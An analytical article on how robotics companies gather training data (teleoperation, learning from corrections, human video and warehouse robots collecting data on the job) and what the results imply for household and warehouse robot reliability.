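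So the lesson from 2024 still holds, but it now applies to the type of data as well as to places and objects. For example, Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of attempts at whole chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of people, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

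### Learning from attempts and corrections

A policy that only copies people has little chance to learn from its own mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence added this kind of practice:

1. The researchers train the model on demonstrations of a task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot tries the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
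3. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. A failed attempt counts as a very large number.
4. These predictions show which actions helped. The software labels each action as good or bad, and labels all the expert's corrections as good.
5. The policy trains on everything, including the bad actions, with the labels attached. When the robot goes back to work, the software asks it for good actions only.

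For step 4, let E be the predicted number of steps left. The advantage of what the robot did over the next n steps is

A = E(before) − [n + E(after)]

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 1,000 more steps. After 50 steps, 950 should remain. If the network now predicts 900, the robot has gained 50 steps. If the robot has dropped the shirt and the prediction has risen to 1,100, it has lost 150. This gain or loss is the advantage, and an action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task.

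This let the robot learn from a flawed attempt without copying its mistakes. Successful attempts per hour more than doubled for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and the failure rate roughly halved. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. In a narrower test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

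The expert's corrections mainly helped with large mistakes. Taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and Amin and colleagues found that even experts do it inconsistently. Small improvements, such as working faster, came from the robot's own practice.

Practice also takes robot time and human work. Learning to assemble cardboard boxes took two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. If every attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the tests, this one task would have taken 320 hours of robot time, nearly as much as all the household recordings from wheeled robots used to train π0.5. People had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

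### Keeping the failures

π0.7, released in April 2026, is the newest model that Physical Intelligence has named. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain that they trained it on many recordings that the company might once have discarded, including failed demonstrations and earlier models' attempts. Each recording carries a label for its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and marks wherever the robot made a mistake. At work, the robot receives a request for fast, top-quality performance without mistakes.

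With this method, one model matched the separate versions of π∗0.6 the company had trained for laundry, espresso and boxes. It did worse when the researchers removed either the labels or the earlier models' attempts. Failed attempts can therefore improve both a policy and a simulator, although somebody has to label them.

π0.7 can also combine things it has learned separately. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot got partway. When a person talked it through each step, it did much better, and after several such sessions the model learned to give itself the instructions. The closest examples that the company found in its own recordings were two of a robot closing an air fryer.

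In another test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training had included no laundry folding with those arms. Its success rate matched that of expert operators. That is impressive but a fairly low standard, because the arms are hard to control and the operators were also using them for this task for the first time, without practice.

Both tests are evidence against the idea that every new chore needs thousands of its own demonstrations. But they cover only a few tasks, and the air fryer task still required a person who knew how to use the appliance.

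None of the robots in these studies is a full humanoid. They have one or two arms with simple grippers, on a wheeled base or fixed in place. The π0.5 robots have 18 or 19 degrees of freedom, fewer than a single human hand. Wheeled humanoids are starting to use the company's models too. Popa (2026) reports in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* that one from Robot.com packs orders and loads boxes. But a robot with legs and five-fingered hands would be harder to teleoperate, and data from 100 homes might not be enough for it.

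### Why Levine thinks robots may improve faster than cars

In September 2025, Levine told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that his median estimate was about five years until robots could run a household on their own. Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars, which Google began developing in 2009.

Levine accepted that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving. But nobody would let a teenager learn to drive without an instructor, while many parents would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised. The child may break a plate, but most mistakes are easy to put right. A robot that corrects its own mistake finishes the job and also learns how to avoid it next time. A car often can't do this because the mistake may be a crash.

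Levine therefore thinks robots can start useful work earlier and improve while doing it. People nearby can help, and have good reason to, since they want the job done. Levine also thinks 2025 was a much better starting point than 2009, because machine vision had improved and language models could supply some common sense.

The results for π∗0.6 support the main part of this argument. The robot improved by making mistakes on real shirts and boxes. Most of its failures in box assembly came from running out of time, which poses little danger.

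Mistakes by robots that handle objects usually do less damage than mistakes by cars, but this gives the robots less of an advantage in learning than it seems to. A driving policy can crash thousands of times in a simulator and learn from every crash, and Tesla owners supply corrections when they take over. Simulators for handling objects are less accurate, so these robots need to make more of their mistakes in the real world. The lower damage partly makes up for this disadvantage.

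### Mistakes that a robot can't undo

Some mistakes a robot could make in a home are permanent, such as shrinking a jumper or bleaching a carpet, and leaving a gas ring on could kill somebody. Others, such as leaving a freezer door slightly open, are reversible only if someone notices in time. A robot that folds a shirt badly gets immediate feedback and can refold it, but one that leaves a freezer open may get no feedback until the next day.

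Levine acknowledged that some household tasks are critical to safety. The proposed answer is common sense, which would let a robot predict the result of an action without trying it. For example, a language model can predict what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. But a robot also has to use this knowledge at the right moment. The Gemini robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, even though it used a model related to ones that could easily have predicted the problem.

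Reliability is also a problem, even when mistakes are harmless. Levine's goal is a robot that can follow one set of household instructions for six months or a year, cooking dinner at six and doing the laundry on Saturdays. A robot that did 30 chores a day would do about 5,500 in six months. To have an even chance of finishing them all without help, it could fail at most about once in 7,900 chores.

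The target is much easier to meet if the robot can correct its own mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, it can make one mistake in every 790 chores and still meet the target. This is probably the best argument for Levine's optimism, and it is a reason for companies to record many examples of recovery from mistakes.

Still, π∗0.6 failed about one attempt in ten on several tasks, far more often than one in 790. Reaching that rate would take between six and seven halvings. One course of practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, but later halvings are likely to need more data. At a 10% failure rate, 600 attempts produce about 60 failures to learn from, whereas at one in 790, collecting 60 would take about 47,000 attempts.

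Public demonstrations are too short to establish a very low failure rate. Amin and colleagues ran their espresso robot for 13 hours, which is enough time for about 230 drinks at 200 seconds each, the time limit in their tests. Even if every drink had been perfect, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%, the 95% confidence bound given by the rule of three.

Being good at recovery doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. If 100,000 homes each had a robot doing 30 chores a day, and one chore in a million caused serious damage, there would be about three serious accidents a day. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping robots away from hobs, medicines and bleach, or by requiring someone to be at home. Those limits are sensible for a first product, but they mean the robot can't yet run the household by itself.

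Levine's argument is therefore more convincing about when robots can start work than about when people can leave them alone. Levine, too, puts more weight on the starting date, and hoped in 2025 that a robot would be doing something useful for real customers within a year or two. There has been some progress. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a partner's wheel loader, with nobody inside, filling a dump truck at a commercial site. But Physical Intelligence itself still had no revenue in late October, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

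### Why not hire 100 times as many operators?

Levine told Patel that Physical Intelligence didn't yet know what data to record. He said more of the same data could take a robot from ten tasks to 100, but making it faster, more reliable or better at unusual situations might require different data. Scaling up before knowing which data it needed would waste a lot of the company's money.

Physical Intelligence's partners now record demonstrations, train a model, test it on their robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. One company had trouble with inside-out clothes, and another with an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop. This works well while failures are common, but an operator can't demonstrate a problem that nobody has seen.

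## Recording people instead of robots: Generalist, Figure and Tesla

Teleoperation requires a robot for every hour of data. People already wash dishes, sew clothes and pack boxes all day without robots, and a company that could train robots on recordings of that work would have something like Tesla's supply of driving data.

A car's log already contains the actions the software has to learn, but a recording of someone washing a plate captures the motion of a human hand, which no robot has. A robot company has to convert that motion into robot motion, and how hard that is depends on what the person wears while being recorded.

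### Grippers, gloves and cameras

Recordings of people are easiest to convert into robot movements when the person wears a robot-like hand. Generalist's workers wear "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as pincers that capture small movements and images. If the robot has a similar gripper, its software only has to work out the arm's joint angles that move the gripper along the same path. The wearer can also feel an object push back, which helps people work faster and more smoothly than when they teleoperate a robot. But two pincers can't do everything that ten fingers can, and a person may reach into places that the robot's arm can't.

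Instrumented gloves record every finger's movement, even when an object hides the fingers from the camera. Converting those movements for a robot is harder because its fingers have different lengths and joints from a person's. Ordinary motion-tracking gloves also don't measure force.

Egocentric video needs only a camera on the head or chest, so it is the cheapest method and interferes least with the work, but it also records the least information. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person video of skilled work, describes its data as "action-free". Software has to estimate where the fingers are, often when the object in the hand is hiding them.

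That software is improving. NVIDIA's EgoHand reconstructs a hand in 3D from a single camera. According to 智东西's *诺亦腾机器人高精度手部数据开放* (2026), its training data include video paired with motion capture accurate to less than a millimetre. A small amount of expensive data can therefore make a large amount of cheap video more useful. But even a perfect reconstruction of the hand's movement does not measure grip force.

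### How EgoScale turns a human hand into a robot hand

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested how much a humanoid with five-fingered hands can learn from such video. The team, most of it at NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of recordings, mainly from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, factories and schools. They converted the recordings as follows:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved through the room and where 21 points on each hand were, relative to the camera.
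2. It combines the two to find the wrist's position in the room, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the arm.
3. It measures the wrist's movement from the start of each short stretch of video. If the matrix W(t) is the wrist's position and orientation at time t, the movement is ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹W(t). A robot can make the same movement from wherever its own wrist happens to be.
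4. An optimiser finds the joint angles that best reproduce the human hand's pose on a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, without bending any joint past its limit.

The model then learns to predict the wrist movements and joint angles from an image and a written instruction. Models that learned only wrist movements often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early.

Next, the researchers trained the model on about 50 hours of recordings of people and four hours of recordings of teleoperated robots, doing similar tabletop tasks and filmed from matching viewpoints. Finally, the model learned each test task from 20 or 100 robot demonstrations.

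To measure the effect of scale, the team trained versions on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human data and skipped the matched recordings. The average score on the robot's tasks, with partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting people's movements in new videos fell in almost a straight line against the logarithm of the hours:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a mean squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

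Even so, the line can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero at roughly three million hours. The coefficients are given to so few digits that the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The trend has to flatten before then, and some companies already plan to collect more than three million hours.

The matched recordings were essential when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, the full model folded shirts in 88% of attempts. With the same amount of data per bottle, it unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. Versions failed when their training left out either the 20,000 hours of video or the roughly 54 hours of carefully matched recordings.

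Human video also raised the success rate of a robot with three-fingered hands by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, after the researchers added some recordings of that robot. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) still lists as an open question how well the method works for hands very different from human hands.

NVIDIA has since used far more video. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced the company's GR00T 2 model in November. NVIDIA trained the model on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of hand-held gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

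That is a smaller gain than EgoScale's, even though the model trained on nearly 20 times as much video. The tasks were different, but the model presumably also learned some of what it could get from human video from its gripper and robot data. If so, human video is most useful to a company that has little other training data.

GR00T 2 also needs very few demonstrations of a new task. On 50 tasks the robot had never done, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time with five demonstrations of each task, or less than three minutes of data per task.

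### Generalist's half a million hours

Generalist has tested its recordings of people in a similar way. By November 2025 it had 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 a week. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training versions of a model on different amounts of this data, then training each further on 16 sets of tasks. The researchers measured how well each version predicted the next action in recordings it had not seen, and fitted a power law:

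L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded action sequences, and Dc and α are constants for a given set of tasks. Each doubling of D multiplies the error by 2^(−α), so the error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. This curve is therefore more believable in the long run than EgoScale's straight line.

The model has to be big enough to benefit. Versions with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept learning.

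A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will work, and NVIDIA's driving models left the road despite having one. Generalist therefore also compared the versions in blind tests on real robots. More pretraining data led to higher success rates when each version had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, required more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

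GEN-1, released in April 2026, needed much less robot data. Generalist pretrained it on over 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices and none from robots, then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Success rate | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

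The difference between the first two columns is the best evidence that the recordings help, because it compares the same kind of model with and without them. GEN-1 had more data, better algorithms and some practice by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the last improvement came from the extra data.

Generalist chose these tasks and acknowledges that other tasks haven't reached 99%. Its long demonstrations are also weaker evidence than they look. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

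In August 2026 Generalist reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that a newer model could learn a simple task from a single example. The company recorded a person doing the task with hand-held grippers for 3 to 12 seconds and put the recording in the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tried the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time over ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. That rose to 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task.

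These tasks are short, and a robot that fails four times in ten isn't ready for work. But a humanoid's open-ended list of jobs is less of a problem if each new job takes five minutes of somebody's time to teach. For robots with simple grippers, Generalist's results are strong evidence that recordings of people can replace most of the robot data.

### Figure and Tesla choose cameras

Tesla has committed more heavily to video. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that the company had moved away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation for its Optimus humanoid. Workers instead filmed themselves doing chores, with cameras mounted on a helmet and a backpack. Tesla takes a similar approach to driving, but for Optimus, software has to infer the workers' movements, and the rig doesn't record forces.

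Figure began filming people in homes in 2025, with help from Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 residential units. In the first result from Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned from human video alone to walk through a cluttered home to a named place, such as the fridge. That is impressive, but the robot only had to learn where to go, which a camera shows well. It didn't have to handle objects or learn how hard to squeeze them.

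Figure's later test of whole chores in unfamiliar homes is more relevant. The robots improved greatly, which suggests that recordings of people help with manipulation too, but they still failed nearly half the time.

In August 2026 Figure revealed Index, an app that pays people to film themselves working. The company's *Introducing Index* reports that users had uploaded 16 million videos and earned $15 million, and were sending in 30 minutes of video every second, which comes to 43,200 hours a day. Figure plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following 12 months.

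Figure's software discards poor recordings and clips too similar to ones it has already accepted, and human reviewers look for fraud. Every 1,000 hours of Index data cover 116 environments, an average of nearly nine hours in each. Physical Intelligence recorded about four hours per home for π0.5.

### The collection rush of autumn 2026

Figure has many competitors in collecting this data. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a plan by the Chinese retailer JD.com to collect 10 million hours of data in two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. Mifeng (觅蜂科技), a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, had produced over a million hours by the end of August. Index had 37.5 million videos by October.

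Demand for video processing is also growing. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that one American customer wants the video-analysis company TwelveLabs to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. The start-up Memories.ai has launched a platform that pays gig workers for first-person video, and its customers include three leading AI labs, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026).

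Some of the data is free. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that NVIDIA has released a tenth of its million-hour collection, which includes head and hand tracking. The simulation company Lightwheel has released another 100,000 hours, according to Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*.

Much of the recording happens in ordinary workplaces. A garment worker told 易 that her factory pays an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera at the sewing machine. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) report in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that factory workers in India are also being asked to wear cameras.

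Filming is only part of the cost of human video. Data recorded without a robot sells in China for about 100–300 yuan an hour, compared with 500–1,000 for teleoperation. But EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing the footage another 500–700. This estimate is presumably for footage with detailed hand tracking and labels for a particular customer. At a total of 600–800 yuan an hour, human video costs about as much as teleoperation and loses its main advantage unless software can do most of the preparation.

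### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called robots' lack of data a "100,000-year data gap". The figure is about how long a person would take to read the text that large language models learn from.

The arithmetic is simple. There are about 5.3 × 10¹⁰ minutes in 100,000 years. Someone who read 230 words a minute, day and night, would get through 1.2 × 10¹³ words, or 12 trillion. The same clock gives these figures for robots and cars:

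| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GR00T 2, human video only | 403,000 | 46 |
| Waymo's scaling study | 447,000 | 51 |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| NVIDIA's full collection | 1 million | 114 |
| JD.com's two-year target | 10 million | 1,140 |
| Goldberg's estimate for text | 877 million | 100,000 |

The gap is large, but it is closing faster than seemed likely in 2025. In August 2026, Index was receiving almost five years of video a day. At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times that rate, which would cut the time to less than seven months, not counting the footage it throws away.

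Robots may not need 100,000 years of data. Waymo's study used about a two-thousandth of that, and Waymo has a working robotaxi. Its cars also learn from data outside the study, and driving is only one task, so a general-purpose robot may well need more. Still, Waymo's robotaxi shows that a machine can be useful in the physical world without training on as much data as a language model.

Language models also became useful with far fewer than 12 trillion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which businesses were soon using to write advertising copy, on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 1,900 years of reading. Index was receiving video at a rate of 1,800 years' worth per year.

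Hours are also a poor unit for comparing text with movement. GEN-1.5 produces 100 actions a second. If Generalist's recordings have the same rate, 500,000 hours contain 180 billion actions, and Goldberg's 12 trillion words are about 67 times as many, compared with a ratio of about 1,750 when both are measured in years. Neither ratio means much, because neighbouring actions are almost identical, while text is far less repetitive.

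One hour of human video can be much more useful than another. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that playing the same clip 100,000 times would add hardly any useful information. Video of a garment worker sewing the same seam all day is nearly as repetitive. Generalist also found that quality and diversity matter more than volume, although the eight datasets in its published comparison led to prediction errors within 5% of one another.

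The value of an hour of human video also depends on the model's earlier training. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study from Physical Intelligence, found that a model learns little from human video until it has trained on enough different places, tasks and robots. After that, human video nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. The study also found that a model without this training represents people and robots as unrelated, and that the two representations overlap more as its robot data becomes more varied.

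Generalist pretrained without robot data, but its workers wear grippers, so its recordings already resemble a robot's. A company that has only video probably needs either varied robot data or carefully matched recordings like EgoScale's to make that video useful.

Models trained on text and pictures can also fill some of the gap, though they are much better at working out what to do with a glass than how to hold it. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robot benchmark called RoboLab-120. But it took more than 18 seconds per response, which is far too slow to catch a slipping glass.

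So the years in the table overstate the problem in some ways, but they also leave out part of it. If the missing information is how hard people press, 100,000 years of ordinary video might not supply it, and a few thousand hours recorded with touch sensors could be more useful.

Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then letting them collect data on the job.

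## Warehouse robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) recommends that a company start with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, such as sorting parcels. The company then uses the data from this paid work to improve the robot and teach it closely related skills.

Narrowing the job this way gives a robot most of driving's advantages. The company can choose the gripper and sensors for a single task. With a suction gripper, a box of books and a box of tins count as the same kind of object if they have the same size, weight and surface. The outcome is also easy to measure, because a parcel either reaches the right place or doesn't.

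### How Ambi made its sorters useful

Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes robots that sort parcels for companies that ship online orders. Since 2018 it has trained them in simulation to grasp, so it had a product to sell without first collecting data for a long time. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg's *PRIME-1* reports that the company had deployed more than 80 sorting machines by January 2025.

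Simulation usually predicts contact poorly, but those errors probably matter less for suction than for fingers. If the cup seals against the parcel, the robot doesn't have to balance friction at several fingertips.

Ambi also relied on conventional engineering. Its engineers divide the problem into modules that they can test, repair and replace separately. A sorter works roughly like this:

1. Two cameras photograph the parcels, and software compares the images to estimate how far away each surface is.
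2. A trained network estimates where a suction cup could grip and how likely each grip is to succeed.
3. Standard equations convert the chosen spot into joint angles, and a motion planner finds a path for the arm.
4. The arm moves the parcel, and the system records whether the grip held.

Parcels vary so much that the network in the second step has to learn from examples. Ambi knows the exact dimensions of its own arm, so the third step uses equations that need no training data.

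The robots still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people then help. Over four years, the robots sorted 100 million parcels in about 22 years of combined running time, or roughly 500 an hour per robot. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%. That would be far too high for a taxi, but it is tolerable in a warehouse because someone can pick up a dropped parcel.

### What the recordings improved

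The sorters had recorded more than 200,000 hours of work by January 2025. In February 2026, Ambi Robotics reported totals of over 250,000 hours and 150 million parcels. At three drops an hour, those hours would include about 750,000 drops, the kind of mistake robots most need to learn from.

Satish and colleagues used 20 million images from the sorters to train a model called PRIME-1. It first learned to reconstruct one camera's image from another's, so nobody had to label the images. They then trained it further on two of the sorters' tasks, estimating depth and choosing where to grip.

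On test images, PRIME-1's depth error was 19% lower than that of Ambi's previous best model, which had been in use for more than six months. A laser scanner supplied the true distances. The error in predicting a grip's chance of success fell by 16%.

Neither result shows how many fewer parcels the robots dropped. PRIME-1 also differed from the older models in design, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement. But the depth error kept falling as the researchers added recordings, with no clear sign of levelling off.

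By then, Ambi had used only about a tenth of its data for this one job, because it couldn't afford the computing to train on more.

### The case for collecting the data directly

Goldberg's article came out the same day as Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues' *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), an account of a debate Goldberg moderated in Atlanta that May. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments.

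Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Rus said that physics provides clean models of controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. Her group records volunteers as they cook, using sensors that measure movement and also fingertip pressure, which is some of what ordinary video leaves out. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the number of demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

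On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling warned that without models, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't." Aude Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Frank Park added that physical principles can help researchers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining models and data, as Ambi does.

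Goldberg expects systems that learn almost everything from data to win eventually, so the disagreement is about how long that will take. Investors could lose patience waiting for them, whereas a parcel sorter can earn money now. Goldberg has a stake in Ambi, a company that follows this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on that company.

Much cheaper equipment is a reason to expect faster progress, according to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on the blog itcanthink by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods. A mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm once did.

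Data collection has become much faster since the debate. In 2025 Goldberg estimated that the largest dataset from teleoperated robots held about one year of data. At the rates the companies have reported, Generalist's gripper-wearing workers could match Ambi's extra 50,000 hours in five weeks, and Figure's Index app could receive enough video in six days to equal the hours in Ambi's whole archive.

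Working robots are therefore no longer the fastest source of data, but their recordings show a real robot's actions and whether those actions succeeded. Customers also pay for the robots' work.

With conventional engineering, a company may have to repeat much of the work for each new job. Shelton (2026), a co-founder of Agility, told a US Senate subcommittee that before modern AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop a new application for the company's robot. A company could spend that long on each of ten warehouse jobs, but not on everything people do in a home.

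### Humanoids with one job

Agility has given its humanoid, Digit, an even narrower job than Ambi gave its sorters. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Totes vary much less than parcels. ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) compares Digit's hands to grippers or claws.

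Figure's robots had a similarly narrow job at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two of them completed an 11-month pilot there, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives their hours and the number of parts they loaded.

| | Robots | Hours | Objects moved |
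|---|---|---|---|
| Ambi's sorters | over 80 (January 2025) | over 250,000 | 150 million parcels |
| Digit | 3 at GXO | over 65,000 at all sites | over 100,000 totes at GXO |
| Figure 02 at BMW | 2 | over 1,250 | over 90,000 parts |

The count of three robots at GXO comes from Agility's own investor slides, which Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) examines. Agility lists nine customer sites, but its robot counts are hard to confirm. For example, its slides list eight Digits at the parts supplier Schaeffler, while Schaeffler says three.

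Neither Agility nor GXO publishes how fast Digit works. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) estimates that the Georgia site averaged 196 totes a day over its first 17 months, which is no more than one person might move in a shift. An Ambi sorter handles that many parcels in about 25 minutes, but the jobs are different, and Digit's low total could partly reflect how little work the site gave it. Agility does report about 98% accuracy while Digit is on task. If that means 98 totes in 100, Digit would mishandle about four a day.

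Figure's robots loaded about 72 parts an hour before the company retired that model. Boeriu (2026) reports in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* that its successor, Figure 03, began putting parts in order for the assembly line in June 2026. 李 adds in *Figure 03上岗！宝马扩大部署人形机器人，承担更多高强度生产作业* that it also carries materials and sorts stock, so Figure is widening the job.

A narrow job also makes high reliability easier to reach. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour factory trial in which G2, a robot from the Chinese company PIABOT, completed 2,283 tasks without an error. By the rule of three, its failure rate on that job was probably below 0.13%. A household robot would need to be about that reliable across every chore, even if it could fix most of its own mistakes.

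### Who is paying for the data

Goldberg's plan depends on customers who pay while the robots collect data. Investors have paid for most of Digit's experience so far. Agility had revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, as Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $174,362.

*Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) found that nearly two-thirds of Agility's 2025 sales were to investors and other related parties. Most of the revenue came from selling robots outright. The category that includes rentals brought in $213,349, enough to rent one robot for about 25 months at the $8,500 a month Agility plans to charge for its next model.

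At that price, Sankar calculates, Digit costs as much per hour as a warehouse worker if it runs for about 330 hours a month, or two shifts a day. This assumes that Digit works as fast as a person. 钛媒体 estimates that if Digit moved only a fifth as many totes per hour as a person, each tote would cost 2.3 times as much as with human labour, even with the robot working 20 hours a day.

GXO said in August that it had run 45 humanoid pilots with various suppliers but had none in production and had not yet earned a return, according to 钛媒体's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*. That seems to conflict with Agility's description of the Georgia site as a commercial deployment. GXO may mean that the robots are not yet a normal part of its operations, even though it has a multi-year contract for them.

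In October GXO nevertheless announced that Digit would start work at two more of its warehouses in early 2027. GXO has seen how Digit performs on the job, so its decision to expand is better evidence than a demonstration video. GXO may also be paying to learn how to use humanoids before they become profitable.

Sales figures are a poor guide to how many humanoids are working. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing real work. The Chinese company Unitree sold 5,215 that year. In the first nine months of 2025, research and education accounted for 73.6% of its humanoid revenue and industrial uses for 9%.

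Deutsche Bank expects manufacturers to ship nearly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Investors have put almost $12 billion into humanoid start-ups this year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). With that funding, companies can afford to lose money on early deployments for some time.

If Agility's largest order goes ahead, Digit could become a major source of data. The customer has ordered 1,000 of the next model on a three-year contract, subject to conditions on its features and performance. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, as Agility intends, they would record 7.3 million hours a year. That is more than 100 times Digit's total so far, but the data's value for other jobs would depend on how much of it came from moving totes.

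### Does experience in one job help with another?

When Waymo enters a new city, its cars keep the same controls, sensors and goal. The streets and local driving habits change, but most of the old recordings are still relevant.

To work in a kitchen, a parcel-sorting robot would need a new gripper, because its suction cups couldn't hold a colander, and probably new sensors. Data from 150 million parcels wouldn't teach it to pour soup. It is also harder to score how well a robot has cleaned a kitchen than whether it has sorted a parcel correctly.

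Satish and colleagues measured one small part of this problem. When they repeated the first stage of PRIME-1's training with public image collections instead of Ambi's recordings, the model's error in estimating depth in the sorters was 23% higher.

If this was the same test as before, the model trained on public images did no better than the one PRIME-1 replaced, since 0.81 × 1.23 is almost exactly 1. Nearly all the improvement in depth would then have come from Ambi's own recordings. But the public collections may have been smaller, so the amount of data could explain some of the difference.

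Judging depth should be one of the easier skills to transfer, because the geometry of two cameras is the same everywhere. Skills that depend on a particular gripper and object should be harder. The experiment tested whether outside data helps with sorting, not the reverse, so sorting data might still help a robot in a kitchen. A model that has learned to judge distances from millions of parcels could plausibly need fewer kitchen images than one trained from scratch.

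Physical Intelligence's results are more encouraging, since recordings of laboratory robots doing other jobs helped its household robots. But those recordings covered many robots and tasks, so the results don't show that a lot of data from one job would have helped as much. Lin and colleagues' study of single tasks also suggests that repeating a task in one place soon stops helping.

A company that wants to build a general-purpose robot should therefore give its robots a second task well before it has recorded 150 million examples of the first. Ambi has started to add one with AmbiStack, which stacks packages instead of sorting them. Ambi says its accumulated data helped AmbiStack reach the market three times faster, but by then the company also had experienced engineers and existing customers.

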